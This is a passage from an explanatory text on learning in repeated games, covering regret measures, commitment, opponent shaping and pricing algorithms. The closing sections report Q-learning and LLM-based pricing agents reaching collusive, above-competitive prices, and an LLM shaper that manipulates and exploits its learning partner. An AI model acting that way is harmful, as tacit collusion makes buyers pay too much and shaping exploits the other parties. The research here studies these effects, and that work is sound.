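is zero whatever the opponent does. The sum of the squares of the R_k⁺ therefore grows, on average, by no more than the sum of the squared changes, which in rock-paper-scissors is at most 5 per round. After T rounds its expected value is at most 5T, so the expected external regret is at most √(5T). That is 224 after 10,000 rounds, or about 0.02 per round.

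Other methods have similar guarantees. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that multiplicative weights with a suitable step size keeps expected external regret below 2h√(T ln n), where h is the range of the payoffs, T is the number of rounds and n is the number of actions. This bound grows slowly with the number of actions. With a payoff range of 2 and 10,000 rounds, it is 419 for three actions and 1,051 for a thousand.

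No method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of T, the number of rounds, against every opponent. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies chooses sides by tossing a fair coin for 100 rounds. The matcher expects to earn zero whatever she does. But one side usually comes up more often than the other, and showing that side in every round would have earned about 8 on average. Her expected regret is about 8, and it rises to about 80 over 10,000 rounds.

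She also has to randomise. If she followed a fixed rule that her opponent knew, he could make her lose every round. Always playing one of the two sides would have at least broken even against his moves, so her regret would be at least 1 per round. Players who randomise can keep their regret low even in the games where Foster and Young showed that rational players cannot learn to predict each other.

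### When every player has low regret

If all the players have no external regret, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing her recommendation. With the notation used earlier for correlated equilibrium, the condition for the row player is that, for every fixed action q,

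Σ_j Σ_k p(j, k) × [ h(j, k) − h(q, k) ] ≥ 0

The proof uses a mediator who picks one of the past rounds at random and recommends the actions the players took in it. A player's expected gain from committing to q is then exactly her average regret for q. As Hartline stresses, only the record of past play approaches the set, and the players' current strategies may keep cycling.

In a zero-sum game, this result is as good as Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in matching pennies the opponent shows heads with frequency f and the matcher with frequency g. If neither has regret, the matcher averages at least |2f − 1|, which is what she would have earned by always showing the better side, and the opponent likewise averages at least |2g − 1|. Their payoffs add up to zero, so neither minimum can be positive, and both frequencies must be 0.5.

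Low regret also rules out some bad outcomes that fictitious play allows. The two drivers who switched sides together and crashed every round chose each side with its equilibrium frequency but earned nothing. Either driver would have earned an average of 0.5 per round by always keeping right, given the other's choices, so both had high regret. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, point out that if the frequencies of players without regret converge to a Nash equilibrium, their average payoffs also converge to equilibrium payoffs.

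In other games, the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be very large. It can even include distributions in which players use only dominated actions, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show with an example that we can adapt to the drivers. Suppose each driver can also leave the handbrake on, which costs 0.1 whatever the other does, so driving with it on is dominated. If Ann and Bob both keep left in odd rounds and right in even rounds, always with the handbrake on, each earns 0.9 per round. Any fixed action would have matched the other driver only half the time and earned at most 0.5. Neither driver therefore has any external regret, although each would have earned 0.1 more in every round by releasing the handbrake.

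The example is a bigger problem for the standard than for the usual algorithms. Under regret matching, a driver's average regret for an action with the handbrake on is always 0.1 below her average regret for the same action with it off. Once her largest average regret falls below 0.1, the dominated action has negative regret and she stops choosing it. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a class of such rules eliminates dominated actions.

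A player who chooses "right with the handbrake on" has internal regret, because replacing it with "right with the handbrake off" would gain 0.1 each time. If no player has internal regret, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which never include a dominated action. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often credit ordinary no-regret learning with reaching correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse correlated equilibria.

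The main procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell uses internal regret. If a player last chose j and the average of R(j, k) is positive, she switches to k with a probability equal to that average divided by a constant μ. Otherwise she repeats j. After the four rounds in the table, the player's average regret for choosing paper instead of rock is 1/4. If μ is 5, she switches to rock with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays with paper. If everyone follows this procedure, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The procedure needs the chance of repeating an action because two drivers who always switched when they had regret could keep crashing.

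This simple procedure does not guarantee low internal regret against an opponent who sets out to defeat it, but others do. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to convert any method for achieving low external regret into one that achieves low internal regret. The player runs one copy of the method for each action and uses that copy to look for better alternatives to the action. According to Hartline, the conversion multiplies the limit on regret by about √n, so the stronger guarantee is not much harder to achieve.

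### Opponents who react

Regret is easy to calculate because the others' recorded moves stay fixed, but an opponent who reacts would have moved differently if the player had. Take T rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat:

| Player's strategy | Total payoff | Best fixed action against the recorded moves | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | T + 4 | T + 4 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 3T | 5T | 2T |

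Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, the defector earns 104 with no regret and the cooperator earns 300 with a regret of 200. The cooperator's regret is measured against defecting in every round while tit-for-tat keeps cooperating, which could never happen. Her internal regret is also 200, the gain from replacing cooperation with defection under the same assumption.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) conclude in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the usual measure of regret loses much of its meaning when opponents adapt. An algorithm could even lower its regret by what they call "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", which it would do by provoking an opponent into moves against which every action does badly.

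They propose policy regret instead, which compares the player's total with what she would have earned if she had taken the fixed action from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. Write b_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}) for the opponent's move in round t, given the player's earlier moves. Policy regret is then

max over a of Σ_t u(a, b_t(a, …, a)) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}))

Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation has zero policy regret if there are at least two rounds, and constant defection has a policy regret of 2T − 4. The result is now sensible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether low policy regret implies low external regret. This example shows that it does not, because constant cooperation has low policy regret but not low external regret.

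No player can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent whose later behaviour depends entirely on the player's first move, which the player has to make before knowing anything about the opponent.

The prisoner's dilemma gives a less artificial example. Suppose that Bob either always cooperates or plays grim, defecting forever once Ann defects. If Ann never defects and Bob always cooperates, she earns 2 less per round than she could have. If she defects early to test him and he plays grim, she loses about 2 per round for the rest of the game. She can't tell which strategy Bob is using until she defects, so she can't keep her policy regret low against both.

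Ann's best choice depends on how likely she thinks each type of Bob is. If she gives grim a probability of g, testing early in a long game earns about 5 − 4g per round and cooperating throughout earns 3, so she should cooperate if g is above 1/2. Judging players by their regret was meant to avoid this reliance on beliefs. An observer also cannot calculate policy regret from the record of play alone. T rounds of mutual cooperation leave the same record whether Bob was playing grim or would always have cooperated, but Ann's policy regret is zero in the first case and 2T in the second.

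Policy regret is easier to keep low if the opponent remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds. Arora and colleagues repeat each action for a block of rounds and give an ordinary low-regret algorithm only the block's average payoff. With ten-round blocks against tit-for-tat, cooperating averages 3 per round if the previous block was cooperation and 2.7 if it was defection, while defecting averages 1.4 and 1 respectively. Cooperation is better in both cases, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

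Learning this way is slower, because the bound on policy regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and an opponent who remembers one round, the bound after a million rounds is about 0.04 per round, compared with 0.003 for external regret. The method does not help against grim, because grim's memory is not limited to a fixed number of rounds.

Later researchers have tried other comparisons. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) compares a player's reward with what the best of several strategies would have earned if followed from the start, and finds the same difficulty. In its example, Alice can do no better than pick one of two strategies at random. She averages 1.5, while the right strategy would have earned 2.

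*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a measure called RP-Regret, which accounts for how a change in one round affects the opponent's later moves. With the payoffs used here, a single defection against tit-for-tat gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, so it raises the player's total only in the last round. A player who cooperates with tit-for-tat therefore has almost no regret by this measure. But like policy regret, RP-Regret requires knowing how the opponent would have reacted.

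### Whether low regret is a minimum requirement

Defenders of low regret can present it as only a minimum requirement of rationality. Hartline calls it "a lower bound on rationality", because a player who chooses a best response also has no regret. On this view, a player with high regret is not fully rational, and a player with low regret may not be either.

This defence is right in its more modest claim, that low regret is not enough for rationality. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, and the matcher shows heads every time. She earns nothing on average and would have earned nothing by always showing tails, so she has no external or internal regret. The Bayesian learner described earlier would have noticed the pattern and won nearly every round.

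Rationality requires low regret only if a player's actions do not affect what the others do later. In the prisoner's dilemma, every round of cooperation adds at least 1 to a player's regret, whatever the opponent does. A player with low regret must therefore defect in nearly every round, as *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* points out. Yet two patient players who both use tit-for-tat are in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, so each is playing a best response to the other despite a regret of 2 per round. Low regret is a reasonable minimum standard for a commuter choosing a road, but not for someone who will meet the same partner again.

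A regulator may want to ignore reactions because two sellers can keep prices high if each would answer a price cut with one of its own, much like a pair of tit-for-tat players. Both sellers then have high regret, since undercutting the rival's recorded prices would have earned more. Hartline proposes that regulators count a seller as competitive if its swap regret vanishes. Regulators could test this from market data without seeing the seller's code. But they wouldn't know its costs, so they would have to assume the costs that make its regret smallest, and a seller could pass if its high prices looked competitive at higher costs. The proposal is a sensible way to protect buyers, but sellers would fail the test for behaviour that may be in both their interests.

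Among low-regret methods, recent work favours those with low swap regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states that no other algorithm does better in the long run against every possible opponent. Some classic methods for external regret lack this property. Low swap regret also protects a lone learner from exploitation, but *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may not protect several independent learners who face the same strategic player. The paper gives algorithms that do, but they have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and avoiding that computation was part of the appeal of low regret. The paper also proves that a fast method is unlikely to exist for games in general.

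A player may also do better by abandoning a low-regret rule when her opponent follows one. Bajaj, Das and colleagues measure this in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) with a "rationality ratio", which divides the most a player could earn by deviating from a rule by what she earns if both players follow it. They prove that this ratio has no upper limit for regret matching or fictitious play. A ratio above 1 means that she has a reason to deviate, but the size of the ratio means little, because adding a constant to all her payoffs changes it without changing her choices.

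Bajaj and colleagues use a threat to remove, under certain conditions, the temptation to abandon regret matching. In their version, each player follows the rule as long as the other does. If one player deviates, the other switches permanently to the strategy that holds down the deviator's payoff. The threat makes the rule worth following, but a player who carries it out is no longer trying to keep her own regret low.

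## Influencing how other agents learn

A player who knows that her opponent is learning can choose her actions partly to influence what he learns. Her best choice may then be to give up some payoff now, which seems to conflict with the idea that a rational agent maximises its expected payoff.

### Teaching with a dominated action

Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one of the row player's actions is always better than the other:

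| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player 1 more than Up, whatever the column player does. If she always plays Down, he learns to reply with Left and she earns 2 per round. If she always plays Up, he learns to reply with Right and she earns 3. His payoff also rises, from 1 to 2.

Teaching lowers the row player's payoff at first. Suppose the column player uses fictitious play and has seen Down ten times. He switches to Right once Up makes up more than a third of the rounds he has seen, which takes six rounds of Up. The row player gets 1 instead of 2 in each of those rounds and 3 instead of 2 in every later round, so she breaks even after twelve rounds. If she discounts later payoffs by a factor of γ per round, teaching increases her total discounted payoff if γ⁶ is above 1/2, so γ must be above about 0.89.

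She can do better still by mixing. If she chooses Up with probability p, Left earns the column player 1 − p and Right earns him 2p, so he prefers Right if p is above 1/3. When he plays Right, she earns 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p. By committing to a probability just over 1/3, she earns almost 11/3, or about 3.67. Economists call the most a player can earn by committing her Stackelberg value, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that move first. A simpler name is her commitment value. The column player earns only about 2/3 per round, less than the 1 he would earn if she had never tried to influence him.

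The example refutes the rule of maximising the current round's expected payoff, but not the rule of maximising the long-run total, which the row player follows when she chooses Up. Her strategy is not dominated in the repeated game, because always choosing Up earns more than always choosing Down against an opponent who learns. But she now needs a belief about how he learns as well as about what he will do next. If he always chooses Left, choosing Up lowers her payoff by 1 in every round without changing what he does. As Stone (2007) points out in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, an agent that teaches must assume that the others learn, while an agent that learns need not assume that they do anything in particular.

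Teaching also matters less in a large population, where each player has little influence on the others. Fudenberg and Levine note that if players meet random partners and see only their own matches, maximising the current round's payoff is nearly optimal, except for a player so patient that even very distant rounds matter to her.

### Five research agendas

Shoham and colleagues used the teaching game and the rock-paper-scissors tournaments described earlier to argue that researchers had been too quick to make equilibrium their goal. A repeated game has so many strategies that no player can consider them all, so equilibrium may be a poor guide to what people will or should do. They accepted that equilibrium is more useful in simple games repeated many times, and expected two people who played rock-paper-scissors for long enough to approach it.

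They also complained that researchers rarely made clear what a learning rule was for, and separated five possible agendas:

| Agenda | Aim |
|---|---|
| **Computational** | Use learning to calculate an equilibrium or some other property of a game |
| **Descriptive** | Find out how people, animals or organisations learn |
| **Normative** | Find out which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another |
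| **Prescriptive, cooperative** | Design learning rules for a team with a shared payoff |
| **Prescriptive, non-cooperative** | Design an agent that earns a high reward among other agents |

The article by Shoham and colleagues drew several replies. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, noted that direct algorithms often calculate equilibria more efficiently than learning does, though learning is useful when nobody knows the rules of the game. Fudenberg and Levine wrote that the descriptive agenda is the most important to economists, but that prescriptive work can contribute to it because people may have come to use good rules over time. Stone objected that game theory cannot handle many of the problems that interest designers. For example, a robot footballer has ten teammates and eleven opponents and makes a decision ten times a second, so there is little hope of finding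 any equilibrium. *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007) agreed with much of the article, but concluded that the field's central concerns were rather narrow compared with the variety of work that Shoham and colleagues had identified.

Shoham and colleagues favoured their own standard for the non-cooperative prescriptive agenda. The designer chooses a set of target opponents. The agent must earn close to the maximum possible against them, do well against copies of itself, and earn at least close to its security level against anyone else. A player's security level is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In the teaching game, the row player's security level is 2. This standard is less ambitious than a general definition of rationality, but it requires the designer to state which opponents the agent is designed to face.

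### Choosing a learning rule

The normative agenda began with *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004). They argue that agents from different designers have no reason to share a learning rule, so each designer's choice of rule is a move in a game. Their solution is a learning equilibrium, a pair of rules from which neither player can gain in the long run by switching, whatever the payoffs are. An *efficient* learning equilibrium must also reach roughly the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium and make deviations unprofitable within a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially with the number of actions and the precision required.

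Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that efficient learning equilibria exist if each player can see the other's actions and payoffs. If each player has k actions, they first spend k² rounds trying every combination. They then calculate a Nash equilibrium and play it. If either player departs from the plan, the other punishes her. In the teaching game, the players would explore for four rounds and then settle on Down and Left. Brafman and Tennenholtz also prove that there are learning equilibria that maximise the players' total payoff, which in the teaching game means playing Up and Right. If the players cannot see each other's payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. The limit on the number of rounds also doesn't count the computation needed to find the equilibrium, which may be intractable in a large game.

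Fudenberg and Levine object that this approach assumes what economists want to explain. If the question is whether learning leads to equilibrium, we cannot start by assuming that the learning rules are already in one. Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *Learning equilibrium as a generalization of learning to optimize*, maintain that learning equilibrium is the right extension of single-agent learning to several agents. The objection is decisive if learning equilibrium is a prediction, but less so if it is advice to designers, who can publish a pair of rules and point out that nobody gains by being the only one to abandon them. Even then, a game can have many learning equilibria, and a designer needs some reason to expect the others to choose the same one.

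Bajaj and colleagues' rationality ratio measures how far a rule is from this ideal. If both players in the teaching game use fictitious play, the row player earns 2. She could earn up to 11/3 by deviating, so the ratio is about 1.83. The versions of fictitious play and regret matching that punish deviations lower the ratio to 1 if a punished player can earn no more than she would by following the rule. The teaching game meets this condition because the column player can hold the row player to 2 by always choosing Left.

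But the punishment applies to helpful deviations as well as harmful ones. A row player who chose Up in every round would trigger the punishment, even though both players would have gained if the column player had learned to choose Right. A ratio of 1 means that nobody gains by deviating alone, but the rule may still be a bad one for the players to share.

### Exploiting a low-regret learner

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a player can get as close as she likes to her commitment value against any learner with low regret, as long as none of the learner's actions is even weakly dominated. She does not have to announce her commitment. In the teaching game, she chooses Up slightly more than a third of the time, and the learner must eventually choose Right in nearly every round to keep his regret low.

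She cannot earn more than the commitment value if the learner has low swap regret. Each action such a learner plays is nearly the best reply to her average behaviour in the rounds where the learner plays it. She therefore earns no more in those rounds than she would by committing to that average behaviour. A learner with only two actions and low external regret also has low swap regret, so 11/3 is the most she can earn in the long run in the teaching game. She also cannot earn more than the commitment value in zero-sum games.

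With three actions, some common learning rules are easier to exploit. Here is a version of an example from the same paper, in which the learner chooses the column:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player's commitment value is zero. She would profit from Right only if she chose Bottom more than half the time, and the learner would then prefer Middle. Suppose instead that she chooses Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, and that the learner chooses whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, roughly as multiplicative weights does. He chooses Left during the first half. A few rounds into the second half, the total for Left falls below zero, while the total for Middle is still close to −500. Right now has the highest total, so he chooses it for nearly all the remaining rounds.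 She earns 2 in each of those rounds, and her average over the whole game is almost 1 per round.

The learner earns about zero, and no fixed action would have earned him more, so he has no external regret. But he would have gained nearly 500 by playing Middle whenever he played Right, so his swap regret is very high. This is a good reason to prefer rules with low swap regret when an opponent may be planning ahead.

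Deng and colleagues assume that the player knows the game and faces a single learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) examines a player who has to discover the best commitment during play. In one game it describes, the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner follows past totals, but only polynomially if he has low swap regret. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that with two learners, a player may be unable to reach her usual commitment value. The learners' joint play may be a correlated equilibrium that is worse for her than any Nash equilibrium between them.

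Even with low swap regret, the column player in the teaching game earns only about 2/3 per round against the row player's best commitment. He could do better by choosing Right if she chose Up in the previous round, and Left otherwise. Always choosing Up then earns her 3 per round, compared with 2.5 for alternating and 2 for always choosing Down. If she is patient, she will always choose Up, and he will earn 2 per round.

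This rule would give him regret against some opponents. If she chose Up at random 40 per cent of the time, he would average 0.68, whereas always choosing Right would have earned him 0.8. But his rule makes random play unattractive to her, because she would average only 2.4.

### Users who misreport their goals

People increasingly leave repeated decisions, such as bidding for advertising space, to learning agents. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether a user should report her true payoffs to such an agent. An agent with low regret does well against the other agents' recorded play, but that play depends partly on its own behaviour. By misreporting her payoffs, the user can change what the other agents learn.

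In the teaching game, if both users report their payoffs truthfully to low-regret agents, the agents learn Down and Left, and the row user earns 2. If she instead tells her agent that Up against Left gives her 5 rather than 1, Down is no longer dominant in the reported game. In that game's only equilibrium, her agent plays Up with probability 1/3 and the column agent plays Left with probability 1/4. The agents' average play approaches this equilibrium, and her true payoff is about 3.17. The more she exaggerates, the less often the column agent plays Left and the closer her true payoff gets to 11/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant strategy has a reason to misreport whenever commitment would lead to a different outcome, provided that she can misreport freely enough.

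The column user can respond by exaggerating how much he likes Left when the other agent plays Down. His agent then chooses Right only if Up is very likely, and if both users exaggerate enough, the outcome approaches Up and Right. Both users are then better off than if they had told the truth.

In another of their examples, misreporting harms both users. Two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2. Here are the results for different reported costs:

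| Reported costs | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Both report 1/2** | 1/6, 1/6 | 1/36, 1/36 |
| **One reports 3/8** | 1/4, 1/8 | 1/32, 1/64 |
| **Both report 2/5** | 1/5, 1/5 | 1/50, 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its agent produce more, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. In the equilibrium of the reporting game, both firms understate their costs and earn less than if both had been honest. So even when each agent maximises the reward its user gave it, the users' choice of rewards can lead them into something like a prisoner's dilemma.

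Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use the same idea to prove a general limit on learning rules that aim for the highest total payoff. Such rules are meant for systems like wind farms, where each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it. Every player sees only its own past actions and payoffs. One existing rule gives each player a "mood". A content player nearly always repeats its action, and usually becomes discontent if its payoff changes. A discontent player tries actions at random and is more likely to become content when the payoff is high. If every player follows this rule, and every group of players can affect someone outside the group, then in the long run the players nearly always choose actions that give the highest total payoff.

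In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 0.5 each, two defectors earn 0.2 each, and a lone defector earns 0.8 while the cooperator earns nothing. The rule leads both players to cooperate. Suppose the row player keeps the rule but feeds it false payoffs for herself, entering 0.02 in place of 0.5, 0.01 in place of 0.2 and 0.9 in place of 0.8. The total is then 0.52 if both cooperate and 0.9 if she alone defects, so the rule leads her to defect while the other player cooperates. Her real payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

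The other player sees only his own payoffs, so he cannot tell whether hers really are different. Shah and Marden conclude that no learning rule that uses so little information can lead to the highest total payoff in every such game without giving some player a reason to abandon it. Brafman and Tennenholtz's players avoid this problem because they see each other's payoffs and can punish anyone who deviates.

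### Opponent shaping

The best-known early method of opponent shaping is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent predicts how its own policy will affect the opponent's next learning step, and takes this into account when updating that policy.

In the teaching game, let x be the probability of Up and y the probability of Right. The row player's expected payoff is

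V = 2 + 2y − x

An ordinary learner treats y as fixed, so it always lowers x and ends up choosing Down. The column player's expected payoff rises with y at the rate 3x − 1. If he adjusts y in proportion to this rate, with a step size of η, a LOLA agent in the row player's position maximises

2 + 2[y + η(3x − 1)] − x

This rises with x at the rate 6η − 1, so the LOLA agent learns to choose Up if η is above 1/6. If η is 0.1, it still learns to choose Down, because the benefit of one learning step is smaller than the reward it loses by choosing Up. For an agent that looked two steps ahead, the rate would be 12η − 1 = 0.2, so it would choose Up.

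*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists this short horizon among LOLA's weaknesses. LOLA also needs the opponent's learning rule and relies on derivatives that are hard to estimate accurately. M-FOS, a method from 2022, treats the opponent's training as one long game in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode. It can then learn from experience which policies have good effects on the opponent later. A 2024 method called SHAPER does this with a single neural network that retains information from both the current episode and earlier ones.

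Advantage Alignment, from 2025, is simpler to apply when there are more than two agents. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the method's formula, in which agent i replaces its own advantage A_i at time t with

A_i(t) + βγ × Σ_j [ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_i(k) ] × A_j(t)

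The outer sum covers the other agents, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. When agent i's recent results have been better than expected, the inner sum is positive and the agent learns to favour actions that help the others; when they have been worse, it learns to favour actions that harm them. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an action lowers agent i's reward by 1 but raises another agent's by 3. If the inner sum is 2, the action scores −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. If the inner sum is −2, the action scores −4. The effect resembles tit-for-tat, although nobody programmed the agent to copy its opponent's moves.

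Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping on language models. They trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to play repeated games. An ordinary learner updated after every 20 rounds, while a shaper updated only after 100 rounds, during which its opponent had learned several times. The shaper also received a summary of the earlier rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round after training:

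| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can earn a smaller but safer reward by hunting hare alone. Ordinary learners settled on hare in 90 per cent of runs, whereas the shaper consistently led its partner to the better equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper at first cooperated enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less.

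These are large effects, but the victims were unusually easy to exploit. The learner in the prisoner's dilemma earned 0.10 per round when it could have guaranteed 1 by defecting. The learner in matching pennies lost nearly every round to a shaper that showed heads and tails equally often, so it would have broken even by always showing heads. A learner that met Shoham and colleagues' security requirement, or had low regret, would not have lost so much. The experiments used one small model, and the players could communicate only through their moves.

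### When every agent tries to shape the others

Garcia Segura and colleagues paired each shaper with an ordinary learner. Meulemans and colleagues point out that shaping methods often assume the other agents are not shaping in turn. If both players use LOLA, each wrongly predicts that the other will take an ordinary learning step. A more sophisticated agent could model its opponent as a LOLA agent, but the opponent might be doing the same.

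Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma even though their predictions about each other are wrong. Stone's example of two "bully" agents playing chicken is less encouraging. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who always dares can teach a learner to yield, and then earns 7 per round. If both players try this, they earn nothing until one gives in. The one who gives in earns only 2, so each has a reason to wait for the other.

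The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues avoid an endless chain of predictions, but only if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they assign some probability to what is actually true. A shaper therefore faces the same difficulty as any other player that has to predict its opponents. Maximising total long-run reward is still sensible, but the best way to do it depends on whether the opponent only learns or is also a shaper.

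### Pricing algorithms

Two sellers who compete every day face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which charging a high price counts as cooperating. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated such sellers with Q-learning programs that could see the previous round's prices. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. On a scale from 0 per cent (the profit in the one-round equilibrium) to 100 per cent (the profit of a monopoly), two sellers typically reached 70 to 90 per cent. In the main experiments, the average was about 85 per cent for two sellers, 64 for three and 56 for four.

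The researchers then forced one trained program to cut its price. The other program responded by cutting its own, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices, so the original cut was usually unprofitable. This suggests the programs had learned to reward high prices and punish low ones, although no designer had intended them to influence each other.

High prices can also result from a failure to learn, without either seller threatening the other. Suppose two sellers face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and remember only the average profit from each price. During a price war, they learn that a low price earns 1. Later they both happen to try a high price and find that it earns 3. If they then stop experimenting, they will charge the high price forever, and neither will discover that a low price would now earn 5.

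*Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argues that imperfect exploration of this kind can explain apparently collusive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (Calvano and colleagues, 2023) accepts that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible, but maintains that the programs learn truly collusive strategies in other conditions. How the programs respond to a forced price cut is therefore much better evidence of a collusive strategy than the high price itself.

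The same question arises for language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. The researchers also found evidence that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices, which suggests some strategic reasoning.

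Buyers pay too much in either case, but the two explanations have different implications for the sellers' rationality. If the sellers would punish a price cut, each may be maximising long-run profit. If they have just stopped experimenting, each could profit by cutting its price, and they earn 3 instead of 1 only because neither has discovered this.
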